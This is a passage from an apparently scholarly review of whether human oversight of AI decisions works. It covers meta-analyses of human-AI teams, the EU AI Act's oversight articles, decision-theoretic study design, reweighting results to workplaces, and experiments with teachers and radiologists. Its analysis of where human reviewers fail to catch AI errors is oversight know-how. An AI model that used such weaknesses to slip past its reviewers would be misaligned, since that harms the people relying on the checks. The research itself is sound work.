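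The results depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). For example, Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

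These percentages also let us estimate roughly how many errors people caught. The AI was wrong about 27 birds in every 100, and people's final answers were wrong about only ten, so people must have been right about at least 17 of the 27. In every 100 hotel reviews, they must have turned at least four of the AI's correct answers into wrong ones, and they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI with it.

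When an agency buys a system because it outperforms the staff, the staff are in the same position as the people checking hotel reviews. This supports Green's explanation of why oversight fails. But people did considerably better on average with AI than without it, which counts against leaving every doubtful case to unaided officials. An agency that cited experiments like these could often show that its staff made better decisions with the algorithm, but not that they improved on the algorithm's own decisions.

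Comparing human-AI teams with the better of the human or the AI alone is not always the right test for a legislator. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the law or ethics may rule out full automation, and then what matters is whether people do better with the AI than without it. Average scores also don't measure how serious the errors were, so a reviewer can lower accuracy and still do a good job, for example by spoiling four trivial answers but preventing one death.

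It is also unclear how closely these experiments resemble real oversight. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as the doctor does. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that researchers may not have studied the arrangements that organisations use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on oversight generally.

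*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes most empirical work in the field as controlled studies in which people check outputs in artificial tasks, with proxy measures of success. Critics could raise the same objection to the visualization papers, so evidence against oversight needs as much caution as evidence for it.

Newer experiments with generative AI have produced the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and code the studies. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The margins of error overlap too much to say that this loss has grown from the −0.23 found in 2024.

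In 2024, explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference, but in the newer studies people gained more over working alone when the AI's answers came with explanations. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because if the AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with it will also raise their scores.

Combinations of a person and an AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis included only three such experiments, too few for a clear result. Dividing the work may well be a better use of people than asking them to check everything, but it does not settle who checks the AI's part.

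Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. This gives some support to the view that experiments understate experts' ability, since studies that rely on crowdworkers may be too pessimistic about trained staff. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

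Only 171 of the 1,955 results, fewer than one in ten, include a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to work out what a human overseer adds to the AI's work. Researchers usually study how much AI helps people instead.

### What Article 14 takes for granted

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it "are enabled" to exercise several of the abilities in dispute. This duty concerns the system's design, so legislators evidently thought that people could exercise those abilities if the system was suitably designed.

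That seems reasonable for the power to override or stop a system, which a provider can supply with a button, but less so for noticing failures. Gaube and colleagues point out that effective oversight also depends on whether errors are detectable at all. When a tool for head scans misses a bleed, its output may look the same as it does for a healthy patient. Even a doctor who understands the tool's general limitations would then see nothing on the screen to show that it had made a mistake on this scan.

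The provision on automation bias requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it, which a short training course could probably achieve. But the studies Green cites found that the bias persists among people who have been told about it, so an organisation could satisfy the wording while its reviewers still accept wrong outputs.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the risk and the circumstances. Their aim is to "prevent or minimise" harm, especially where risks remain after the Act's other safeguards. Oversight is therefore one protection among several, and legislators did not claim that people would catch everything. Reviewers face the errors that testing and better data failed to remove, which may well be the hardest to see.

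The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition in public places. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm only 16% of false matches, but if the same resemblance fools them both, the figure could be close to 40%. Legislators also allowed exceptions for the police, border control, migration and asylum where a double check is disproportionate under the law, and in these areas people can lose their freedom because of a false match.

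Inspectors have no agreed way to establish that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists open problems, including how to decide when overseers recognise their own automation bias and when they understand a system's limits well enough. A provider can show that it supplied instructions and a stop button, but it has no standard way to show that people use them to catch errors.

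*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) makes the same assumption more openly. It simulates the use of AI to flag wrong payments in the main American food-benefit programme, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. It also tries 60% and 100%, so a reader can see how far the conclusion depends on the reviewers. At 60%, review of flagged cases alone brings 17 jurisdictions to the target. Article 14 contains no such number, and legislators did not have to say how much protection they expected or what would follow if there were less.

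The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 of the AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest, which gives organisations until then to find out whether the laboratory findings hold for deployed systems. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance.

Many systems will not have to comply even then. If a system was on the market or in use before the relevant date, the rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. If a private company starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it, Article 14 may never apply to the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. While the amendment was under negotiation, Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk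 Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the rules permanently. The 2030 deadline limits that danger for public authorities but not for private companies.

### Whether a rule can supply what reviewers lack

Defenders of oversight can say that the critics have described bad arrangements and that the law can require good ones. If reviewers fail because they are untrained, hurried or afraid to contradict the system, legislators should require training, time and authority. The AI Act already requires some of this. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use an AI system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Most of the documents Green examined were much less specific.

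This reply is convincing about authority. An employer can give a reviewer the right to reject an output, write it into the job description and avoid punishing anyone who uses it. Time is almost as simple, since an inspector can calculate the minutes per case from the number of cases in a shift. But Article 26 doesn't mention time, and a deployer could dispute whether "support" includes it.

The competence requirement is a problem for this reply. A law can make people attend training, but whether they can then detect the system's errors is an empirical question, and training won't help if the errors leave no visible trace. Legislators who require "necessary" competence assume that overseers can attain enough of it, which the critics dispute. The regulation that delayed Article 14 also relaxed the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand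 AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support such understanding. The duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to do anything useful.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends judging whether oversight is real by the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, near misses, and whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. All of these are better evidence than a reviewer's signature. The number of overrides alone would be a poor guide, because people who reject outputs at random also produce many of them.

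Even excellent reviewers can judge only the outputs they receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs an organisation sends for review. If a system passes on only its low-confidence cases, reviewers will never see its confident mistakes. Article 26 covers whom deployers must appoint, but the choice of which cases to send them is a separate decision that can make even well-chosen reviewers ineffective.

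Some people value oversight for reasons that have little to do with how many errors it catches. They think that a person should answer for decisions that affect someone's liberty or livelihood, and that having a machine decide is degrading. Evidence about missed errors doesn't refute this view, but it does affect who can fairly be held responsible. As Green argues about the Detroit detectives, a reviewer who had no real chance of noticing a mistake is a convenient person to blame for it.

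The guidelines that the European Commission must issue on Articles 14 and 26 could settle part of the dispute by defining what counts as proof. Deployers will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs need not include the reviewer's actions and cannot show which outputs were wrong. If deployers also recorded reviewers' decisions and later determined the correct answers in a sample of cases, including ones that nobody had questioned, they could calculate how often their own reviewers catch errors.

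## The view that it carries over only under stated conditions

Most organisations have to decide whether to rely on reviewers before they have records of how many errors those reviewers catch, so they need to judge which published results apply to them. People who hold the third view think organisations can do this if they compare the study with the workplace feature by feature. A result carries over if the features that produced it are also present in the workplace, and anyone who claims that it does should be able to name those features.

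Decision theory provides a list of features to compare between the study and the workplace. Statistics provides a way to adjust a result when the two differ in a known way, such as the workplace having fewer experts. Both require more information than most published studies contain.

### What makes two decisions the same problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, define a decision problem by five things, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to book a flight:

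- The *state* is the fact that matters and that the person doesn't yet know, here whether the flight will be late.
- The *signal* is the information the person gets, such as the route, the airline and an AI's prediction.
- The *data-generating model* is the probability of every combination of state and signal. It covers how often flights are late and how often the AI predicts a delay in each case.
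- The *actions* are the available choices, here to book or not to book.
- The *scoring rule* gives a number to each action in each state.

A rational person starts from the general probability of each state and uses the signal to update it by Bayes' rule. Let *q*(θ) be the updated probability of state θ, and *S*(*a*, θ) the score for taking action *a* in that state. The best action has the highest expected score:

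best action = the *a* that maximises Σ *q*(θ) × *S*(*a*, θ), summed over all states θ

In one version of the flight example, booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late, while not booking scores −0.5 and 0.8 respectively. If the probability of a delay is *q*, booking has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5*q* and not booking has one of −0.5 + 1.3*q*, so booking is better when *q* is below about 36%. Under a simpler rule that penalises both mistakes equally, the threshold is 50%. A traveller who sees a 40% chance of delay should therefore book under the simpler rule but not under the first.

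The clothing study and the doctor's work with head scans differ in all five respects.

| | Cleaning clothing labels | Reading a head scan with AI |
|---|---|---|
| State | Which of 14 kinds of garment a picture shows | Whether the patient has a bleed |
| Signal | The picture, its current label and its place on the map | The scan, the tool's output and what the doctor knows about the patient |
| Data-generating model | Sellers' labels, about 38% of them wrong | How often scanned patients have bleeds, and how often the tool finds them |
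| Actions | Confirm or change a label, or undo a step | Treat, discharge or order another test |
| Scoring rule | Every correct label counts the same | A missed bleed is much worse than a needless test |

A difference between the laboratory and deployment matters only if it changes which action is best or how easily people can find it. The clothing study is very weak evidence about the doctor, but it would be reasonable evidence about a machine-learning expert cleaning another online shop's labels, because little would change except the pictures.

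The scoring rule also affects whether a person's extra knowledge improves decisions, which is a problem for the argument that experts help because they know things the model doesn't. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) simulates decisions in which a person has information that predicts the state very well, but the same safe action is best whatever that person could come to believe, so the information doesn't improve the decisions. Suppose a hospital wants a second scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 5%, and nothing the doctor could learn about a certain group of patients would bring that chance below 10%. A doctor who can tell the 10% cases from the 60% cases has real expertise, but every patient in the group should still get the second scan.

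### Studies that left participants guessing

If researchers describe a decision problem badly, participants may solve a different problem from the one the researchers score. Hullman and colleagues imagine a flight-booking experiment with this fault. Participants learn that an AI's predictions are right 80% of the time, and that they will lose money for each late flight they book and each punctual flight they turn down. Nobody tells them how often flights are late. They also see the AI's "confidence", but the instructions don't make clear which probability this is.

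Participants need to know how often flights are late to decide whether to act on the AI's prediction. Suppose that 30 flights in 100 are late, and that the AI is right about 80% of the late flights and 80% of the punctual ones. It will predict a delay for 24 late flights and 14 punctual ones, so a flight with a predicted delay has a 63% chance of being late, and participants shouldn't book it. If only ten flights in 100 are late, the AI will predict a delay for eight late flights and 18 punctual ones. The chance of a delay is then 31%, and participants should book despite the warning. A researcher who doesn't tell participants how often flights are late therefore can't fairly fault them for trusting the AI too much or too little.

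Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to find out how common such faults are. Seven studied perceptions or matters of taste, such as reactions to music recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying on the AI too much. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and three of those ten did so only in some of the conditions they compared. Twenty-five did not, and four were unclear. Only seven of the 39 judged participants' answers by the same rule that determined their pay.

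This result weakens the case against human oversight more than the case for it, because critics are the ones who cite experiments on bias. But Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised study can still show that people were more accurate with an AI than without it, even if nobody told participants the scoring rule. Most of the comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are of this kind, so they can still be used as measurements of what happened in the experiments. They are harder to apply elsewhere, because participants who had to guess their goal may have aimed for something different from staff who know theirs.

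When researchers specify the problem fully, they can ask why people fell short of the best possible score. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four reasons. People may start with wrong beliefs about how common each state is, fail to extract the information from the display, update their beliefs badly, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. The reason affects whether the finding carries over to deployment. Staff who have used a system for a year may well have better beliefs about how often it fails than participants who first used it an hour ago, but if the display obscures the relevant information, experience alone may not help them.

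A perfectly specified experiment can still measure the wrong thing. In another imagined study, people see an election forecast and decide whether to vote, but their votes don't affect the simulated result. If researchers made voting costly and explained both facts clearly, the best decision would be never to vote, and the study would measure confusion instead of political engagement. Hullman and colleagues say that extrapolating from an experiment to the real world "will always be a leap of faith". Their framework shows what a study measured, but applying the finding to a workplace still requires an argument that the workplace poses a similar problem.

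### Why differing values block generalization

In *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, Kale (2025) uses the same theory to criticise two habits among visualization researchers. The first, "optimistic atomicity", is assuming that a chart's usefulness comes down to small perceptual judgments that work the same way everywhere. Someone with this habit might expect people who can spot a patch of mixed colours on a map of clothes to be able to find errors in medical records with a similar map. The second, "cautious indeterminacy", is describing a study's setting in great detail without committing to which details matter, so readers have to work out whether the findings apply to them.

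Kale thinks both habits neglect utility, which is how much a decision-maker values each possible outcome. Experimenters use a scoring rule as a substitute for it. Utility determines which action is best and what people need to learn from a display. One of Kale's examples is a pair of studies on predicted bus arrival times. A rider who must not miss the bus needs to know the earliest time it might come, while a rider who hates waiting may care more about the most likely time. A display could suit one rider and mislead the other, so its success with one would be poor evidence that it works for the other.

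In the studies closest to oversight, it is often unclear how much each outcome matters. Kale describes one in which doctors labelled medical images for cancer diagnosis, but the researchers didn't specify how serious each kind of error would be. The doctors probably applied their own professional standards. This may be realistic, but readers can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of each doctor's priorities.

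Workplaces add a further difficulty because several people's values affect a single decision. Kale gives the example of a school leader who recommends a curriculum to a principal and chooses which evidence to pass on. If the two have different aims, the leader may present the evidence selectively. Similar conflicts could easily arise in oversight, where a vendor would like its product to have few overrides, an employer may want quick decisions, and a reviewer may want to avoid blame. An experiment in which one person earns a bonus for accuracy doesn't reproduce this conflict.

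Kale gives a persuasive argument for why results fail to generalize, but it is conceptual. Kale doesn't test whether sorting studies by their decision problems would predict which results carry over. Such a test would provide the best evidence for the third view.

### Reweighting a study's result

If a study and a workplace differ only in who does the reviewing, a simple calculation can correct for the difference. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the general theory, using the example of a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result for Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, researchers can average the Los Angeles effects using New York's mix of ages, without running a second trial.

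The same method works for reviewers:

expected detection rate in use = Σ (detection rate for each type of reviewer in the study) × (that type's share in use)

Suppose experts catch 80% of a system's errors and novices catch 40%. Experts make up 90% of the reviewers in the study but only 20% in the workplace.

- Study: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%
- Workplace: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

An employer who read only the headline figure would expect reviewers to miss about a quarter of the errors, but they would miss more than half. The whole difference arises because the mix of the two groups is not the same at work as in the study. The study itself is sound, and neither group does worse at work.

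The calculation needs a separate result for each type of reviewer, so a paper that reports only the 76% is of little use to this employer. The calculation also needs the share of the system's errors that reaches each type, which may differ from that type's share of the staff. If experts are a fifth of the staff but work more slowly than their colleagues, they will see less than a fifth of the errors.

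Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, simulated a similar problem with programmers who look for defects in code, with or without generative AI. They assumed that AI helps inexperienced programmers most and that experienced ones are harder to recruit. About 175 of the 1,000 simulated programmers entered the experiment, most of them fairly inexperienced. A simple comparison of participants with and without AI greatly overestimated how much AI would help the whole population.

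Two methods of adjustment did much better over 50 runs. One gave more weight to underrepresented participants. It was roughly right on average but varied a lot, because a few people could carry very large weights. The other used the experiment to predict the benefit at each level of experience, then averaged the predictions over the whole population. It was more accurate and more stable. Frattini and colleagues conclude that researchers who already have a sample of students should recruit a few senior engineers rather than many more students. They built the methods' assumptions into their simulation, so it shows only that the methods work when those assumptions hold.

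### When the formula fails

*A type of reviewer is missing from the study.* Suppose the study had included only experts, who make up 20% of the employer's workforce and catch 80% of errors. The employer would not know how many errors the other reviewers catch. The overall rate could be anywhere from 16%, if they caught none, to 96%, if they caught all of them, and no reweighting can narrow this range. The clothing study has this problem because it tested one machine-learning expert and no ordinary annotators.

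*The study and the workplace differ in something nobody measured.* Suppose reviewers at work have half as long for each case, and experts and novices each catch 20 percentage points fewer errors as a result. The true rate of caught errors would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%, but the formula would still give 48%.

Measuring the wrong variable causes a similar problem. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that researchers record people's language skills instead of their ages. Skills don't influence the treatment's effect, but they are correlated with age, which does. The researchers need to adjust the result if New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, but adjusting would introduce an error if New Yorkers are the same age and learn languages earlier. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ.

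Years of experience may be a poor predictor of how well a reviewer works with AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI assistance helped or harmed a radiologist's performance. But *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI. In one study of 18 readers, AI raised the sensitivity of those with under five years' experience to about the level of those with ten or more. However, many of the groups in the review contained a single reader. All these studies also measured diagnosis with AI, and different factors could predict how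 well someone catches the AI's errors.

The rates of 80% and 40% describe how well people catch one system's errors, and they may not hold when the model changes. A new version may make fewer obvious mistakes and leave mostly subtle ones, and reviewers may search less carefully once errors are rare. The rates would then be different, and the prediction would be wrong even if the workforce matched the study's exactly.

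A subtler failure occurs when using the tool changes the reviewers. Suppose a study divides reviewers into attentive and inattentive, and months of using a reliable system make some attentive reviewers inattentive. The employer would have to measure the share of each group after reviewers had got used to the system, because the earlier shares would be out of date. Pearl and Bareinboim show that their formula for age gives wrong answers in cases like this, where the treatment affects the characteristic that researchers use to group people.

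Unmeasured differences are a serious problem in practice. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used data from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. They tried to predict each site's result from another site's, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. Their 95% prediction ranges contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than ranges calculated as if the sites did not differ. Jin and colleagues also cite research on welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation between sites.

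More encouragingly, they found that the unmeasured differences between two sites were usually no larger than the measured ones when both were put on a standard scale. Researchers could therefore use the measured differences to estimate how uncertain a prediction should be. However, these laboratories were all trying to run the same experiment. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when recruitment changes, for example from students to middle-aged people, which is a much smaller change than moving from a study to a hospital.

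### Stating the conditions in advance

A sceptic could use these possible failures to reject any result, since no workplace matches a study in every respect. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers do something close to this when they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing threats to a finding is safer than stating the assumptions under which it would hold, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. Supporters of the third view need to state those assumptions publicly, preferably before anybody knows whether the result will carry over. Otherwise they can explain any outcome by saying that the conditions did or didn't match.

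In psychology, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical paper state which populations its authors expect the findings to apply to, and why. "Populations" here includes materials and procedures as well as people. Authors would specify which features a repeat of the study must preserve, which ones they expect not to matter, and whether the result might depend on when the study was done. They would also state that they have no reason to think anything else matters. In one of the paper's examples, bridge players were overconfident before each session but remembered their past results accurately. Simons and his colleagues expect this to hold for people who regularly compete against the same opponents, but perhaps only in games that combine luck and skill.

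For the clothing study, such a statement might limit the claim to machine-learning experts, to pictures whose correct label a person can see, and to sessions that the developers guide. An employer could then tell that the doctor's work falls outside it. If ordinary annotators later failed with the tool, this would show where the finding stops applying without discrediting it. But the value of such a statement depends on the reasons behind it. Authors can list plausible limits without testing any of them, and they will leave out any conditions they haven't noticed.

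*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, sets more demanding standards for studies of AI, with 33 guidelines under five principles, including external validity. Several guidelines would provide what the reweighting formula needs. Researchers should measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to groups, decide in advance which subgroups to compare, and keep the model version fixed. They should also name situations to which readers should not extend the findings. Subgroup comparisons require large samples, because testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself.

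The guidelines include a template for a well-limited claim. It has places for the population and task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect and its margin of error, the outcome, the comparison and the period, and ends with a statement that anything broader needs more evidence. A claim based on Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado would fit the template well, but one based on the clothing study could not, because that study had no randomised comparison. The guidelines also recommend a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which neither of the Colorado trial's main results on hospital visits would meet.

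Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as the paper acknowledges. They are also written for trials that give some people access to AI and others none, so a trial could follow all 33 and still not report how many of the AI's errors people caught.

### Work without a known scoring rule

The most obvious objection to this view is that real work rarely has a known scoring rule. Hospitals don't tell their doctors, for example, that missing a bleed is 40 times as bad as ordering a needless scan. If two decision problems match only when their scoring rules match, and nobody can write down the rule for the workplace, then the laboratory task can't be compared with the real one.

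Kale's answer is to ask people what they value, using methods common in behavioural economics. Researchers in the second bus study did this when they surveyed riders about their preferences and used the answers to set realistic rewards in an experiment. A hospital could ask its doctors how many needless scans they would accept to avoid one missed bleed. Their answers would probably vary, which would be useful because it would show how far the doctors disagree about what they are trying to do.

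An employer often doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. The reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs caught 30 of the 50 errors and wrongly rejected 95 correct outputs. Using this reviewer is better than accepting every output if a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm (95 ÷ 30). A stricter reviewer might catch 40 errors but wrongly reject 295 correct outputs. That is ten more errors caught and 200 more false alarms, so the stricter reviewer is better only if a missed error is more than 20 times as bad. An employer who is sure that the ratio is between five and ten can therefore choose the first reviewer. This works only if the study reports hits and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure weights both mistakes equally.

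*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) propose extending this reasoning to every possible ratio when the scoring rule is in doubt. They rely on a result from David Blackwell's work in the 1950s on comparing sources of information. One source is at least as valuable as another for every decision problem if it is at least as valuable under each of a family of simple scoring rules. Each simple rule corresponds to a person who changes their action when the probability of a state crosses some threshold, such as 5% or 50%. If one interface gives more valuable information than another at every threshold, a hospital can prefer that interface without knowing its own scoring rule.

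Often neither interface is better at every threshold. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out that any ranking then depends on context, and that in medicine the better interface can depend on the threshold for intervening. Blackwell's comparison is also about how much an ideal user could gain from the information. A rushed doctor may gain less from the richer display than from the simpler one, so researchers would still have to test real users at the thresholds that matter.

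These methods can deal with uncertainty about the scoring rule, but not with disagreement over whose rule to use. If a hospital's managers care mainly about the cost of extra scans and its patients care mainly about missed bleeds, the same study could justify using reviewers under one group's rule but not under the other's. Someone with the authority to choose a rule has to do so before anyone can say whether the evidence carries over.

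## Whether reviewers know what studies and rules assume

The three views differ most over what reviewers know. People who expect experts' success to carry over to deployed systems think a reviewer at work knows much the same things as the experts in the studies. Critics reply that reviewers often lack that knowledge, or have it and don't use it. Neither side usually says which knowledge it means, and a reviewer may need at least four kinds. The doctor who reads head scans with an AI tool needs all of them.

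- *Knowledge of the subject* lets the doctor recognise a bleed. A study may recruit radiologists, while the person using the tool at night may be an emergency clinician with less practice in reading scans.
- *Knowledge of the data* means knowing what information the system uses and what it leaves out. The clothing expert was using the pictures in a project of his own. Staff in Douglas County worked with a risk score that other people had built, and some wrongly thought that it used parents' criminal records.
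- *Knowledge of how the model fails* tells the doctor which outputs to doubt. Researchers have the right answers to their test cases, so they can tell participants how often the AI errs. At work there may be no such count, and an update to the model can make an old one wrong.
- *Knowledge of the limits of one's own judgment* helps the doctor decide which reading to believe when the two conflict. People learn this from feedback. A researcher can give it after every case, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear about a bleed that both the doctor and the tool missed.

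Developers of VIS4ML tools rarely state which of these they assume. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions the system's limits and automation bias. The rest is covered only by Article 26's broad requirement of "necessary competence".

### Who takes part in the experiments

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions mostly test people who have little of this knowledge. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 80 papers, mostly on high-stakes fields such as medicine, finance and the courts. Many of the tasks called for professional training, but experts were "seldom the subjects of study". Researchers often chose a task because a dataset was available, which is partly why so many experiments involve predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Lai and colleagues think it is unclear whether results from crowdworkers would hold for judges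 or doctors.

Little had changed five years later. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Laypeople or crowdworkers took part in 20 of them. In 45% of the experiments the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI instead of building one. The review is small and leans towards computing conferences, so it under-represents the medical literature, where doctors take part more often.

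In nearly all of these 22 experiments, participants also had an advantage over most reviewers. They gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they at least knew when they disagreed with it. A doctor whose screen already shows the tool's output, for example, has no independent answer to compare with it.

Evidence about correction tools therefore comes mainly from machine-learning experts, and evidence about AI advice mainly from laypeople. Lai and colleagues recommend that researchers report participants' knowledge of the field separately from their knowledge of AI. The clothing expert knew a lot about AI, a crowdworker usually has neither kind of knowledge, and an experienced doctor may know medicine but not AI. An employer can learn little from these studies about professionals who check a system that somebody else built. Two large experiments with professionals are closer to that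 situation.

### Teachers who could work out the right grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers almost everything they needed to find an error. Each teacher saw one piece of student work, already graded 5 out of 10, and a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and the others saw work with only one, for which the fair grade was 2.

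The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away.

| Average distance from the fair grade | 5 attributed to a colleague | 5 attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
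| Grade too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had assigned the grade. The remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and about 0.2 points (14%) larger without that adjustment. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

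Even so, teachers were not good at correcting lenient grades. Whichever label they saw, they ended up further from the fair grade in the lenient case than in the harsh one. Teachers who could have found the right answer by counting were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points away on average, and the label explains only a small part of that. Some may have had reasons, since several said in their comments that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when they grade.

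Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took an AI's harshness as a sign of competence, and their statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the effect to the AI's perceived ability. Their other figures fit this explanation poorly. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even in the harsh case, though by a smaller margin than in the lenient one. They also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying the grading they had just done.

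The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and little effect among the rest. These differences are uncertain because some margins of error overlap. If they are real, an employer who picks reviewers for their confidence with technology could be picking the people most likely to defer to it.

Subject knowledge can't have been the main obstacle in this experiment, since the list supplied it. That makes the study a clean test of whether the source of a grade affects how far people correct it, but an unusual test of oversight, because real reviewers rarely get a list of what is right and wrong. The teachers also graded only one exercise, in a survey, and no student depended on the result. The average distances don't show how many teachers noticed the error.

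### Radiologists who misjudged what the AI added

The 227 radiologists studied in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) had no such list and had to weigh uncertain evidence. They read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. (Yu, Moehring and colleagues analysed the same data.) The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

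Most participants (159) read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. For each abnormality, participants used a slider to rate its likelihood and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

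The AI alone agreed more closely with these specialists than 78% of the participants did. Participants' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its estimates, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%. A white patch on an X-ray could be pus or blood, for example, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while no cough makes cancer more likely. The specialists had also seen the history, which probably favoured participants who saw it too, but the result still supports the argument that people can contribute information the model lacks.

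The AI's average effect was zero because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Seeing the AI's estimate helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident, and usually right, that there was no abnormality.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how people combine two sources of evidence. They worked with odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

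log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from one's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and to their own reading (*d* = 1), but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

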